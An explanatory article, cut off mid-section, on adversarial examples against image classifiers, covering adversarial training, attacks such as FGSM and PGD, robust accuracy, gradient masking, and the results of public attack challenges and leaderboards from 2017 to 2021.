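# Public attack challenges and leaderboards for adversarially trained models: how they work and what they measure

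## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, the model is an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker alters the picture's pixels by amounts a person would barely notice, and the model switches from the right class to a wrong one. Some researchers who train models to resist such changes publish their models and invite outsiders to attack them. These public attack challenges rank attacks on a leaderboard by how far each one lowers the model's accuracy.

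Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change to an image that most increased the network's prediction error, and found changes that people could hardly perceive. The same altered image could fool a second network trained on different data. This makes transfer attacks possible, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and then tries it on the target.

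Researchers did not at first know why such a small change does so much damage. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation based on a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value moves by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, so with weights averaging 0.1 in size, moving each value by 3% of the brightness range shifts the total by about 9. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Neural networks are not linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.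 They also changed an ImageNet photo classifier's answer with a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. The problem persists, judging by the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Threat models and the ℓ∞ bound

An attacker with no limits can always win, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states the rules for the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and points out that a defence without a threat model is either impossible or trivial to refute.

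An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the model's weights and knows how the defence works, while a black-box attacker has less access, perhaps only the ability to send in images and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, but the reverse does not hold.

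Capability means what the attacker may change, and by how much. Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ bound, which lets the attacker change every pixel value at once, each by up to a limit ε. For MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, ε is commonly 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it is usually 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range.

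MNIST can use a much larger ε than CIFAR-10 because its digits consist almost entirely of ink and blank paper. People can often still read them through noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. A useful ε must be below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

Nobody expects real attackers to respect such a bound. Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited but defend it because it is exact enough to test against, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules.

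### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the model's loss, a number measuring how wrong its answers are, small on average over the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that objective:

min over θ of E ( max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

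Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows, and E denotes the average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, while the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the trainer could get this quantity close to zero, no allowed attack would work, including attacks not yet invented.

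Adversarial training is an attempt to solve this problem by alternating between attacks and weight updates. The trainer takes a batch of images, attacks each one using the model's current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and moves on to the next batch. Each batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed. Danskin's theorem justifies the adjustment by showing that, for a smooth loss, the gradient computed at the worst-case change to the images gives a direction that lowers the inner maximum. Real networks are not perfectly smooth and real attacks find the worst change only approximately, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

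The guarantee therefore depends on how well the attack used in training solves the inner problem. If the attack misses the worst change to an input, the model is trained on a weaker one.

### From one step to many

The cheapest attack in use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model, this is the best possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. For a neural network, the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting image, and it may have changed by the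 time the attack has moved a distance ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and looking again after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point within the bound around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
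3. Project: put any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back on the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, keeping any version that the model gets wrong.
5. Start again from another random point if there is computing time left.

For example, a pixel with brightness 100 and a bound of 8 can range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the step is 2, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because the other pixels have also moved, the next step takes it down to 106. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot change direction in this way.

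Restarts matter because the loss has many local peaks, and each run of the attack climbs to whichever is nearest. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which half of all starting points lead to an adversarial example and the rest lead to an image that the model still classifies correctly. One run from a random starting point therefore succeeds half the time. The chance that at least one run succeeds rises to 1 − (1/2)² = 75% with two runs and about 99.9% with ten.

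The difference between one step and many shows up starkly when each attack serves for training. In the conference version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues (2018) trained the same large CIFAR-10 network in three ways and measured its accuracy on the test images at ε = 8/255:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
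| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network in the middle row seems almost immune when judged by FGSM alone, and is even more accurate under that attack than without it, but PGD fools it on every image. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains how this can happen. Training against a one-step attack can either make the model robust or merely make the attack ineffective. In the second case, the attack produces examples so weak that even undefended models classify them easily.

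PGD training did not collapse in this way, but training against a seven-step attack takes about eight times the computation of ordinary training, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that newer robust models have narrowed this accuracy gap but not closed it. The PGD-trained network resisted PGD on all of its training images but on fewer than half of the test images.

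### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

What one would like to know about such a model is its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every change the threat model allows. For n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a model f that returns a label,

robust accuracy = (1/n) · #{ i : f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ ∈ S }

where # counts the images that meet the condition. The difficulty lies in the word "every". Even an attacker who keeps to whole brightness steps has 17 options for a typical value in a CIFAR-10 image, from 8 down to 8 up, and there are 3,072 values, which makes roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single picture. No known shortcut works in general: Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that exact computation under bounds of this kind is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

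So researchers run attacks instead. An attack picks one allowed change δᵢ for each image, and its attack score is the accuracy that remains:

attack score = (1/n) · #{ i : f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ }

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change, including the one used in the attack. Every such image therefore also counts towards the attack score. The attack score may also include images that the model would misclassify under a different allowed change. It is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the two are equal only if the attack succeeds on every image where success is possible.

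Ordinary test accuracy may be too high or too low by chance, and testing more images reduces the error. A weak attack can only make robust accuracy look too high, and reducing this error takes a better attack, not more images. For example, the same MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

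Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD came close to the true worst case. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the peaks it reached all had similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out isolated higher peaks that such a search would miss.

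Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and several attacks can give a tighter one if their results are combined image by image, so that an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. For example, if a model classifies images 1 to 9 correctly and image 10 incorrectly, and attack A fools it on images 1, 2 and 3 while attack B fools it on images 3, 4 and 5, each attack alone leaves six correct answers out of ten. Reporting the two scores separately therefore suggests a robust accuracy of 60%. Together, the attacks fool the model on five images, which lowers the score to 40%. The true robust accuracy may be even lower.

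Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count, though they add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a fixed set called AutoAttack, which counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds. On a CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and co-authors, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and the combination reduced it slightly further, to 18.50%. The bigger benefit was protection against relying on an attack that doesn't work. One of the four left the model's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as with no attack, so it had not fooled the model on a single image.

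### Gradient masking

If an attack finds no adversarial examples, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its true loss under the worst-case attack and its measured loss under the attack used. A model can therefore score well because it is obscure to that attack, even if it is not robust.

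The usual source of obscurity is gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. It can arise from the scale of the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class and converts into probabilities. Multiplying all the raw scores by 1,000 doesn't change the model's decisions, because the highest score is still the highest. But it brings the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss shrinks towards zero, and the computer rounds it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays where it started. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and co-authors, whose accuracy was 79.67% under PGD with the usual loss but 40.22% under the four attacks together. When they divided the raw scores by a constant, PGD began to work.

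Defensive distillation, an early defence, had the same weakness. According to *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), it cut the success of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but attackers got back to almost 100% by targeting the raw scores instead of the probabilities. Transfer attacks also evade it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), FGSM failed when applied directly to distilled models but succeeded when the attacker computed the gradients on a substitute model.

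Masking can also arise when a defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values, or when it adds randomness, so that the gradient points in a different direction each time it is computed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five symptoms: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attacker without the weights beats one who has them, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, raising ε does not help the attacker, and an attack with no bound still fails on some images. An unbounded attack should always succeed, because it can replace the image with a different one. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which is a large part of why that method remained trusted when other defences of the period were broken.

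Passing these checks does not prove that an attack is strong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test: planting adversarial examples in the defended model and checking whether the attack finds them. If the attack misses these, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Testing one's own defence

In most papers, the people who build the defence also run the attacks on it. A stronger attack can only lower the robust accuracy they report, while a mistake in the attack, such as a badly chosen step size, raises it. The mistake is hard to detect from the result because a broken attack and a robust model produce the same high score. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to try as hard as they can to show that their finished defence does not work, which is difficult after months spent building it.

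A defender's claim covers all attacks, so a single attack that works is enough to refute it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that this asymmetry penalises defences for being incomplete, while attacks are never penalised for the same reason. The paper still lists tests that ignore the particular defence among the field's recurring problems.

Researchers testing their own defences have often overestimated robust accuracy, even in good faith. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defence papers and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them, with a difference of more than ten percentage points for 13. Such outside checks were rare. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, one set out to re-test earlier ones. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had instead invited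 anyone to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, hoping to measure robustness more accurately than they had with their own attacks.

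## Contests in which attackers do not hold the target model

Mądry and colleagues kept the weights of the target networks secret from entrants for the first months of their 2017 challenges. The MNIST challenge opened in late June and stopped taking black-box entries on 15 October, and the CIFAR-10 challenge opened in July and stopped taking them on 10 December. Mądry and colleagues then released the weights and set up separate leaderboards for white-box attacks.

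### The hidden-weight phase

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure on the MNIST challenge's web page, and the CIFAR-10 challenge followed the same one.

1. The organisers train a network and keep its weights and the random seed used in training secret. They publish the training code, the architecture and a SHA-256 digest of the weight file. They also release two other networks for practice, one adversarially trained and one trained on ordinary images.
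2. An attacker builds an altered version of all 10,000 test images, usually on a substitute model, and emails the file to the organisers.
3. The organisers run a script that checks whether every pixel value is within the bound (0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10) and counts how many of the images the secret network still classifies correctly.
4. They reply with the network's answer for each image and its overall accuracy. A valid attack that leaves a lower accuracy than all earlier ones goes to the top of the leaderboard.

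Without the weights, an attacker cannot compute gradients on the target. The seed also had to stay secret, because anyone who knew it could rerun the public training code and get nearly the same network. Requiring the whole test set stopped attackers from submitting only the images that were easiest to get misclassified, and the script stopped them from winning by changing pixels more than allowed.

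Emailing finished images also made it impractical for attackers to use the model's answers to guide an attack. Each reply revealed one answer per image, and the published rules didn't limit the number of entries, so someone could send in two files and then merge them, keeping whichever version of each image had fooled the network. But an attack that needs hundreds of answers per image would have taken hundreds of emails.

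The digest let attackers check that the organisers had not changed the network during the contest. SHA-256, a standard function, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Any change to the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same string. By publishing the digest in advance, Mądry and colleagues committed themselves to one set of weights without revealing it. If they had retrained the network to resist the leading entry, the file they released at the end would not have matched the digest. The digest alone could not show that they had scored the entries on that file, but participants could check this by running their own images through the released network and comparing its answers with those they had received by email.

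### What the transfer attacks achieved

These are the main results from the two leaderboards, including the best entry on each. The CW loss in some rows uses the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities.

| Target | Attack | Entered by | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AdvGAN | AdvGAN team | 92.76% |
| MNIST | PGD on three adversarially trained copies | Florian Tramèr | 93.54% |
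| MNIST | FGSM (CW loss) on a different architecture | Florian Tramèr | 94.36% |
| MNIST | FGSM (CW loss) on the ordinary practice network | organisers | 96.08% |
| MNIST | PGD on the adversarially trained practice network | organisers | 97.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD on the adversarially trained practice network | organisers | 63.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM (CW loss) on the adversarially trained practice network | organisers | 67.25% |
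| CIFAR-10 | FGSM (CW loss) on the ordinary practice network | organisers | 85.23% |

The success of an attack depended heavily on the choice of substitute. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on an adversarially trained network lowered the target's accuracy far more than attacks built on an ordinary one. On MNIST, a single adversarially trained copy was a poor substitute, but Tramèr's attack on three copies at once left accuracy about four points lower. An image that fools three independently trained networks is more likely to exploit something they share with the target.

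AdvGAN trains a second neural network to produce the changes, so it doesn't need a separate search for each image. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes a version for attackers who don't have the target's weights. It trains a local copy to imitate the target's outputs and keeps updating the copy as the attack develops. In the paper's tests, this version succeeded on more than 90% of MNIST images, against 30% when the copy was not updated. Under the challenge's rules, attackers could not keep collecting the target's outputs, and AdvGAN left the target with 92.76% accuracy.

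On CIFAR-10, nobody beat the organisers' own result of 63.39%. Mądry and colleagues list four entries for this phase, all their own, which they had included as reference points.

In the 2017 version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach" and presented the challenges as a way to support this claim further. They repeated the phrase in the 2018 conference version and reported that the best of about fifteen MNIST submissions had left the model with roughly 93% accuracy, and that no CIFAR-10 submission had improved on their own attack. They considered their models significant progress because other researchers had often broken defences quickly. They were more cautious about CIFAR-10, where they called the network's resistance "still far from satisfactory".

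Fifteen submissions is a small number, and the CIFAR-10 leaderboard does not show whether any outsider made a serious attempt. A more basic reason for caution is that a model's accuracy under transfer attacks depends both on its robustness and on how well adversarial examples carry over from the substitute models people choose. Mądry and colleagues expected transfer attacks to be weaker than attacks with full access, and their tests had confirmed this.

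A later experiment separates these two factors. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) attacked the two networks after their release, but as if the weights were still secret. Their attack, SignHunter, uses no substitute model. It could submit up to 5,000 altered versions of each image and see the loss for each. It starts by moving every pixel value up or down by the full ε, then reverses all the moves and keeps the reversal if the loss rises. It does the same for the first half of the pixels, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single pixels.

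SignHunter reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 91.47%, slightly below AdvGAN's result. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy to 47.16%, more than 16 points below the unbeaten 63.39% from the first phase, using an average of 569 queries per misclassified image. PGD with access to the weights reduced accuracy to 45.71% in the same comparison. Hiding the weights therefore made little difference once an attacker could observe the loss, and almost all of the CIFAR-10 network's apparent extra robustness in the first phase came from the ban on queries. That phase mainly tested transferability, and for CIFAR-10 it gave a very loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

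Three later contests gave attackers different kinds of access and ranked them in different ways:

| Contest | Access to the target | Limit on the change | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | none | ℓ∞, from 4/255 to 16/255 | average success against all opponents |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 1,000 answers per image | none, but smaller changes score better | median size of the change against the top five opponents |
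| CVPR 2021 | gradients, for the submitted program only | ℓ∞, 8/255 or 4/255 | average error rate of 15 models |

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a competition for the 2017 NIPS conference, a large machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. It had one track for defences, one for untargeted attacks and one for targeted attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argued that such a contest is less conclusive than a proof but imitates real conditions much better than a defender's own tests. NeurIPS (2017) listed no monetary prizes for the competition, but the final round drew 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks.

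Participants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. An attack program received images in batches of 100, with a limit ε on how much it could change them. The organisers drew ε at random for each batch from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and cut back any change that exceeded it. The program had 500 seconds per batch and could not query the defences, so it had to produce images that would fool unknown models. The final test used 5,000 new photographs that the organisers had kept secret, so participants could not tune their programs to them.

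A defence d received a point for each image it classified correctly, averaged over the set A of attacks and the N images:

defence score = (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

Here a(Iₖ) is attack a's version of image k, yₖ is the correct label, and the bracket equals 1 if the two sides match and 0 otherwise.

Unlike robust accuracy, a defence's score here is an average over attacks, so weak attacks raise it. Judging from the published raw scores, 145 attacks counted, so an attack that fooled a defence on every image would lower the defence's score by at most 1/145, or about 0.7 percentage points.

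The winning defence, by a team called TsAIL, scored 95.3% on average but 11.8% against the attack that worked best on it. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from the defence in 24th place, which averaged 87.2%. These worst-case figures overstate robustness, because Kurakin and colleagues used the single most effective attack on each defence rather than the most effective attack on each image.

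TsAIL's defence was a denoiser, a neural network trained on adversarial examples from many models to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues noted that such defences can work when attackers know nothing about them but have failed in the white-box case. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) later concluded that this denoiser was not robust to adversarial examples.

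The competition was more informative about attacks. TsAIL won both attack tracks with a method that dealt directly with the problem of transfer. FGSM is often too weak, while a many-step attack tends to exploit peculiarities of the substitute that other models do not share. TsAIL's method takes many steps but gives each one momentum, by adding the current gradient to a running total of earlier ones:

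gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The number μ controls how much of the earlier total remains, and the attack moves each pixel according to the sign of gₜ₊₁. Keeping part of the earlier total steadies the direction and helps the attack get past poor local peaks. In the untargeted track, the attack fooled the defences on 78.2% of images on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' best baseline, an FGSM attack. Several teams were still using momentum in the CVPR contest four years later.

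The NIPS design tested the transferability of attacks well, because each attack had to work against about a hundred independent defences. For defences, it measured resistance to the average entrant. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes a contest the following year with the same three tracks, the same time limit and a similar range of ε.

### The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

The organisers of the next year's contest, one of whom had also helped organise the 2017 contest, thought that defending against such general attacks was too easy. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) proposed letting attackers query each model and tailor their adversarial examples to it. Attackers could submit up to 1,000 queries for each test image, and the model returned only its predicted class, without probabilities or gradients. Brendel and colleagues regarded this kind of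 attack as more realistic and harder to defeat by gradient masking.

Query access made several other rules necessary. A model had to give the same answer to the same image every time, which ruled out defences that rely on randomness. It also had to treat each image independently of earlier ones. Otherwise, it could have stored the original image when the attack first submitted it and returned the same label for every altered version. If a model produced an error instead of a label, the organisers counted this as a success for the attacker.

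There was no fixed ε. An attack looked for the smallest change that would fool the model, and the organisers measured its size by the ℓ2 distance: square the change to every pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. For a model m, they ran the five best attacks, A₅, on every test image s and computed

model score = median over s ( min over a ∈ A₅ ‖ s − ŝₐ ‖₂ )

where ŝₐ is the adversarial example that attack a found. The minimum combines the attacks image by image, so adding a weak attack cannot improve a model's score, as it could in 2017. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track* (2018) adds that an image the model already misclassified counted as a distance of zero. A model that got more than half of the unaltered images wrong would therefore have scored zero, however robust it was on the rest.

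An attack's score was also a median, taken over the test images and the five best models, and lower scores were better. On the leaderboard of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018), the top three entries have scores of 1.600, 1.639 and 2.124.

The defence that came first of 1,995 submissions in its track used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the model's output on an image and its output on an attacked version of that image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that the defence beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean distance, but this is not the margin in the official ranking, which used the median. The two can differ a good deal because one image that is very hard to attack pulls up the mean.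 For distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, the median is 2 and the mean is 4.

The competition took far more computation to run than the 2017 challenges, where scoring an entry took one pass over 10,000 images. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in a later chapter also called *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, considered 100 attacks, 100 models and 200 images. At 1,000 queries per image for each attack on each model, a full evaluation would need two billion queries, or up to 925 days on one graphics processor. They instead used a knockout that tested every attack against every model on ten images, moved the better half on to twenty images, and so on, which reduced the time to at most 82 days.

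Transfer still mattered even though attackers could query the models. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, who won the untargeted track, built adversarial examples on a collection of substitute models, several of them adversarially trained. They used each example only as a direction in which to move the original image. Their program moved the image until the target's prediction changed, then searched for the shortest distance at which this happened. It refined the best result with a random walk along the boundary between the two classes. They found that adversarially trained substitutes gave better directions, which fits the CIFAR-10 results of 2017.

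All three top defences relied on adversarial training. *Guessing Smart* (2018), an account by the runners-up in the targeted attack track, notes that denoisers, the type of defence that won in 2017, were absent from the winning models. This suggests that query access filtered out some defences that had looked strong only against transfer attacks.

After the contest, Brendel and colleagues also attacked the three winning defences using four gradient-based methods with full access to the weights. The defences had done clearly better than the baselines against the contest's own attacks, but this advantage carried over to the white-box setting only "to a small extent". Of the three later contests, this one came closest to measuring the robustness of individual models. However, it measured robustness against the five best attacks at the time, with the attacker limited to 1,000 answers from the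 model, so the same model's score would fall if those attacks improved.

### The CVPR 2021 competition

In 2021, Tsinghua University and Alibaba ran a contest alongside CVPR, a computer-vision conference, to find better attacks for evaluating defences. Participants submitted only attacks. Each program had white-box access while it ran, meaning it could read the model's raw scores and compute gradients from them. In the later stages, however, participants did not know which models their programs would face.

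*Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-stage contest in which more than 1,600 teams took part. The first stage used 15 known models, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, with 1,000 images from each dataset. The best 100 teams went on to attack a second set of 15 models, which the organisers kept secret so that nobody could adapt an attack to them. The best 20 teams then ran their attacks on the same secret models with 10,000 images from each dataset.

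An attack A scored the average error rate that it caused across the set M of models and the set D of images:

Score(A) = (1/|M|) · Σᵢ (1/|D|) · Σⱼ 1( Mᵢ(A(xⱼ)) ≠ yⱼ )

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if model Mᵢ misclassifies the attacked image and 0 otherwise. The formula also counts images that a model would have misclassified without any attack. A score of 51% means the models' average accuracy on the attacked images was 49%.

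An attack could use, on average, fewer than 100 gradient computations and fewer than 200 predictions per image. Because these limits were averages, an attack could save computation on some images and use it on others. Team S3L, which came third, tested the models with PGD and estimated that about 50% of images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible. The remaining 10% had adversarial examples that took many steps to find, and S3L considered these images the key to beating other teams.

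S3L therefore tried to identify the hopeless images early. It first attacked each image with a bound larger than ε, for example twice as large, and gave up on the image if that failed. S3L acknowledged that this filter had no theoretical guarantee. The winning team, green hand, also skipped images that seemed too difficult based on their loss. Skipping is sensible under a fixed budget, but the score then counts a skipped image as one that the model withstands, even if nobody has attacked it thoroughly.

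The top six scores in the final were 51.104, 50.961, 50.955, 50.895, 50.888 and 50.887. The final used 15 models with 10,000 images each, or 150,000 model-image pairs. The gap between first and sixth place equals about 325 pairs, and the gap between fifth and sixth one or two. Among these six teams, only green hand kept the same rank, first, in all three stages. BorderLine was second of the six in both earlier stages but finished fourth.

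The gap to standard PGD was much larger. BorderLine published first-stage scores for successive versions of its attack, and plain PGD, the first version, scored 46.18. Choosing starting points that made the model's logits (its raw class scores) more varied raised this to 51.76. Targeting the wrong classes one after another, adding momentum and refining the choice of starting points together added only 0.64 points. UM-SIAT, which placed second, used the scale of the logits to detect gradient masking in many of the models, and replaced the usual loss with one that rescales the logits.

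These results show that 100 gradient computations, used efficiently, can reveal several points of error that plain PGD misses. They are less informative about any particular model because the score is an average over fifteen models. Dong and colleagues also encouraged attacks that were not specific to one model, and they included only adversarially trained models, partly because these have usable gradients and no randomness. The contest therefore measured how efficient an attack program was and how well it worked on unfamiliar models of a similar kind. Afterwards the organisers added the top five attacks to a public benchmark, where researchers could upload new attacks and defences.

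## Leaderboards for attacks on released weights

With the weights public, an attacker could compute gradients on the target network itself and check a score before submitting. Mądry and colleagues left the rest of the submission procedure unchanged. The white-box leaderboard for MNIST opened in November 2017, and the organisers stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

### How far the scores fell

These are the main entries on the MNIST board:

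| Date | Attack | Entered by | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, one run | organisers | 92.52% |
| Nov 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | organisers | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | Gradient attack on the best-chosen target class | Samarth Gupta | 88.85% |
| Aug 2018 | Distributionally adversarial attack | Tianhang Zheng | 88.79% |
| Feb 2019 | Interval attack | Shiqi Wang | 88.42% |
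| Aug 2019 | MultiTargeted | Sven Gowal | 88.36% |
| Jan 2020 | Square Attack | Francesco Croce | 88.25% |
| Feb 2020 | PGD with output-diversified starts | Yusuke Tashiro | 88.13% |
| Oct 2020 | PCROS | Chen Wan | 88.04% |
| Aug 2021 | Guided Local Attack | Siyuan Yi | 88.00% |

The leading score fell from 89.62% to 88.00%, a difference of 162 images in 10,000. Gupta's entry, the first from outside, accounted for 77 of them, and the eleven outside entries that followed accounted for the other 85 over more than three years.

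Restarting PGD had lowered accuracy more than all of these entries combined. A single run of 100-step PGD left accuracy at 92.52%, close to the 92.76% that AdvGAN had reached without the weights. With 50 restarts, the model misclassified another 290 images.

On CIFAR-10, transfer attacks had reduced the network's accuracy to 63.39%. Mądry and colleagues opened the white-box leaderboard in December 2017 with a 20-step PGD attack that used the network's weights and reduced accuracy to 47.04%. Even FGSM, which takes only one step, reduced accuracy to 54.92% when it used the network's own gradients, which was lower than many steps on a substitute network had achieved.

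Later attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 score by about three more points. Zheng's attack reached 44.71% in August 2018. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues reported 44.51% for an attack by Croce and Hein and 44.03% for their own. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) lowered the score to 44.00%. The best white-box attack therefore causes 1,939 more misclassifications than the best transfer attack, and the organisers' single run of PGD accounts for 1,635 of that difference.

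Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who had won the defence track of the 2018 contest with TRADES, published the weights of two TRADES models and kept a similar leaderboard for each. The bound is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.031 (slightly less than 8/255) for CIFAR-10.

| Date | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial entry | PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 96.07% | 56.61% |
| initial entry | PGD, 1,000 steps | 95.60% | 56.43% |
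| Jun 2019 | FAB | 93.33% | 53.44% |
| Oct 2019 | MultiTargeted | – | 53.07% |
| Feb 2020 | PGD with output-diversified starts | – | 53.01% |
| Mar 2020 | Square Attack | 92.58% | – |
| Dec 2020 | EWR-PGD | 92.47% | 52.92% |
| Aug 2021 | ITA | 92.46% | 53.85% |

The models classified 369 fewer CIFAR-10 images and 361 fewer MNIST images correctly under the best entries than under the short PGD runs. These drops are more than twice the drop on Mądry's MNIST board, but they start from weaker baselines. Most of the decline came in June 2019 from Croce and Hein's FAB attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. On CIFAR-10, the leading score fell by only 15 images in the fourteen months after MultiTargeted.

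### One run for each wrong class

MultiTargeted changes only the loss that PGD climbs. Ordinary PGD often uses the margin loss, which compares the logit of the correct class, z_y, with the highest logit among the wrong classes:

margin loss = max over t ≠ y of ( z_t ) − z_y

The margin loss is above zero exactly when the model is wrong. Because of the maximum, the attack always pursues whichever wrong class is ahead at the moment, even if that class can never overtake the correct one within the bound. MultiTargeted instead assigns one wrong class t to each run and climbs

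L_t = z_t − z_y

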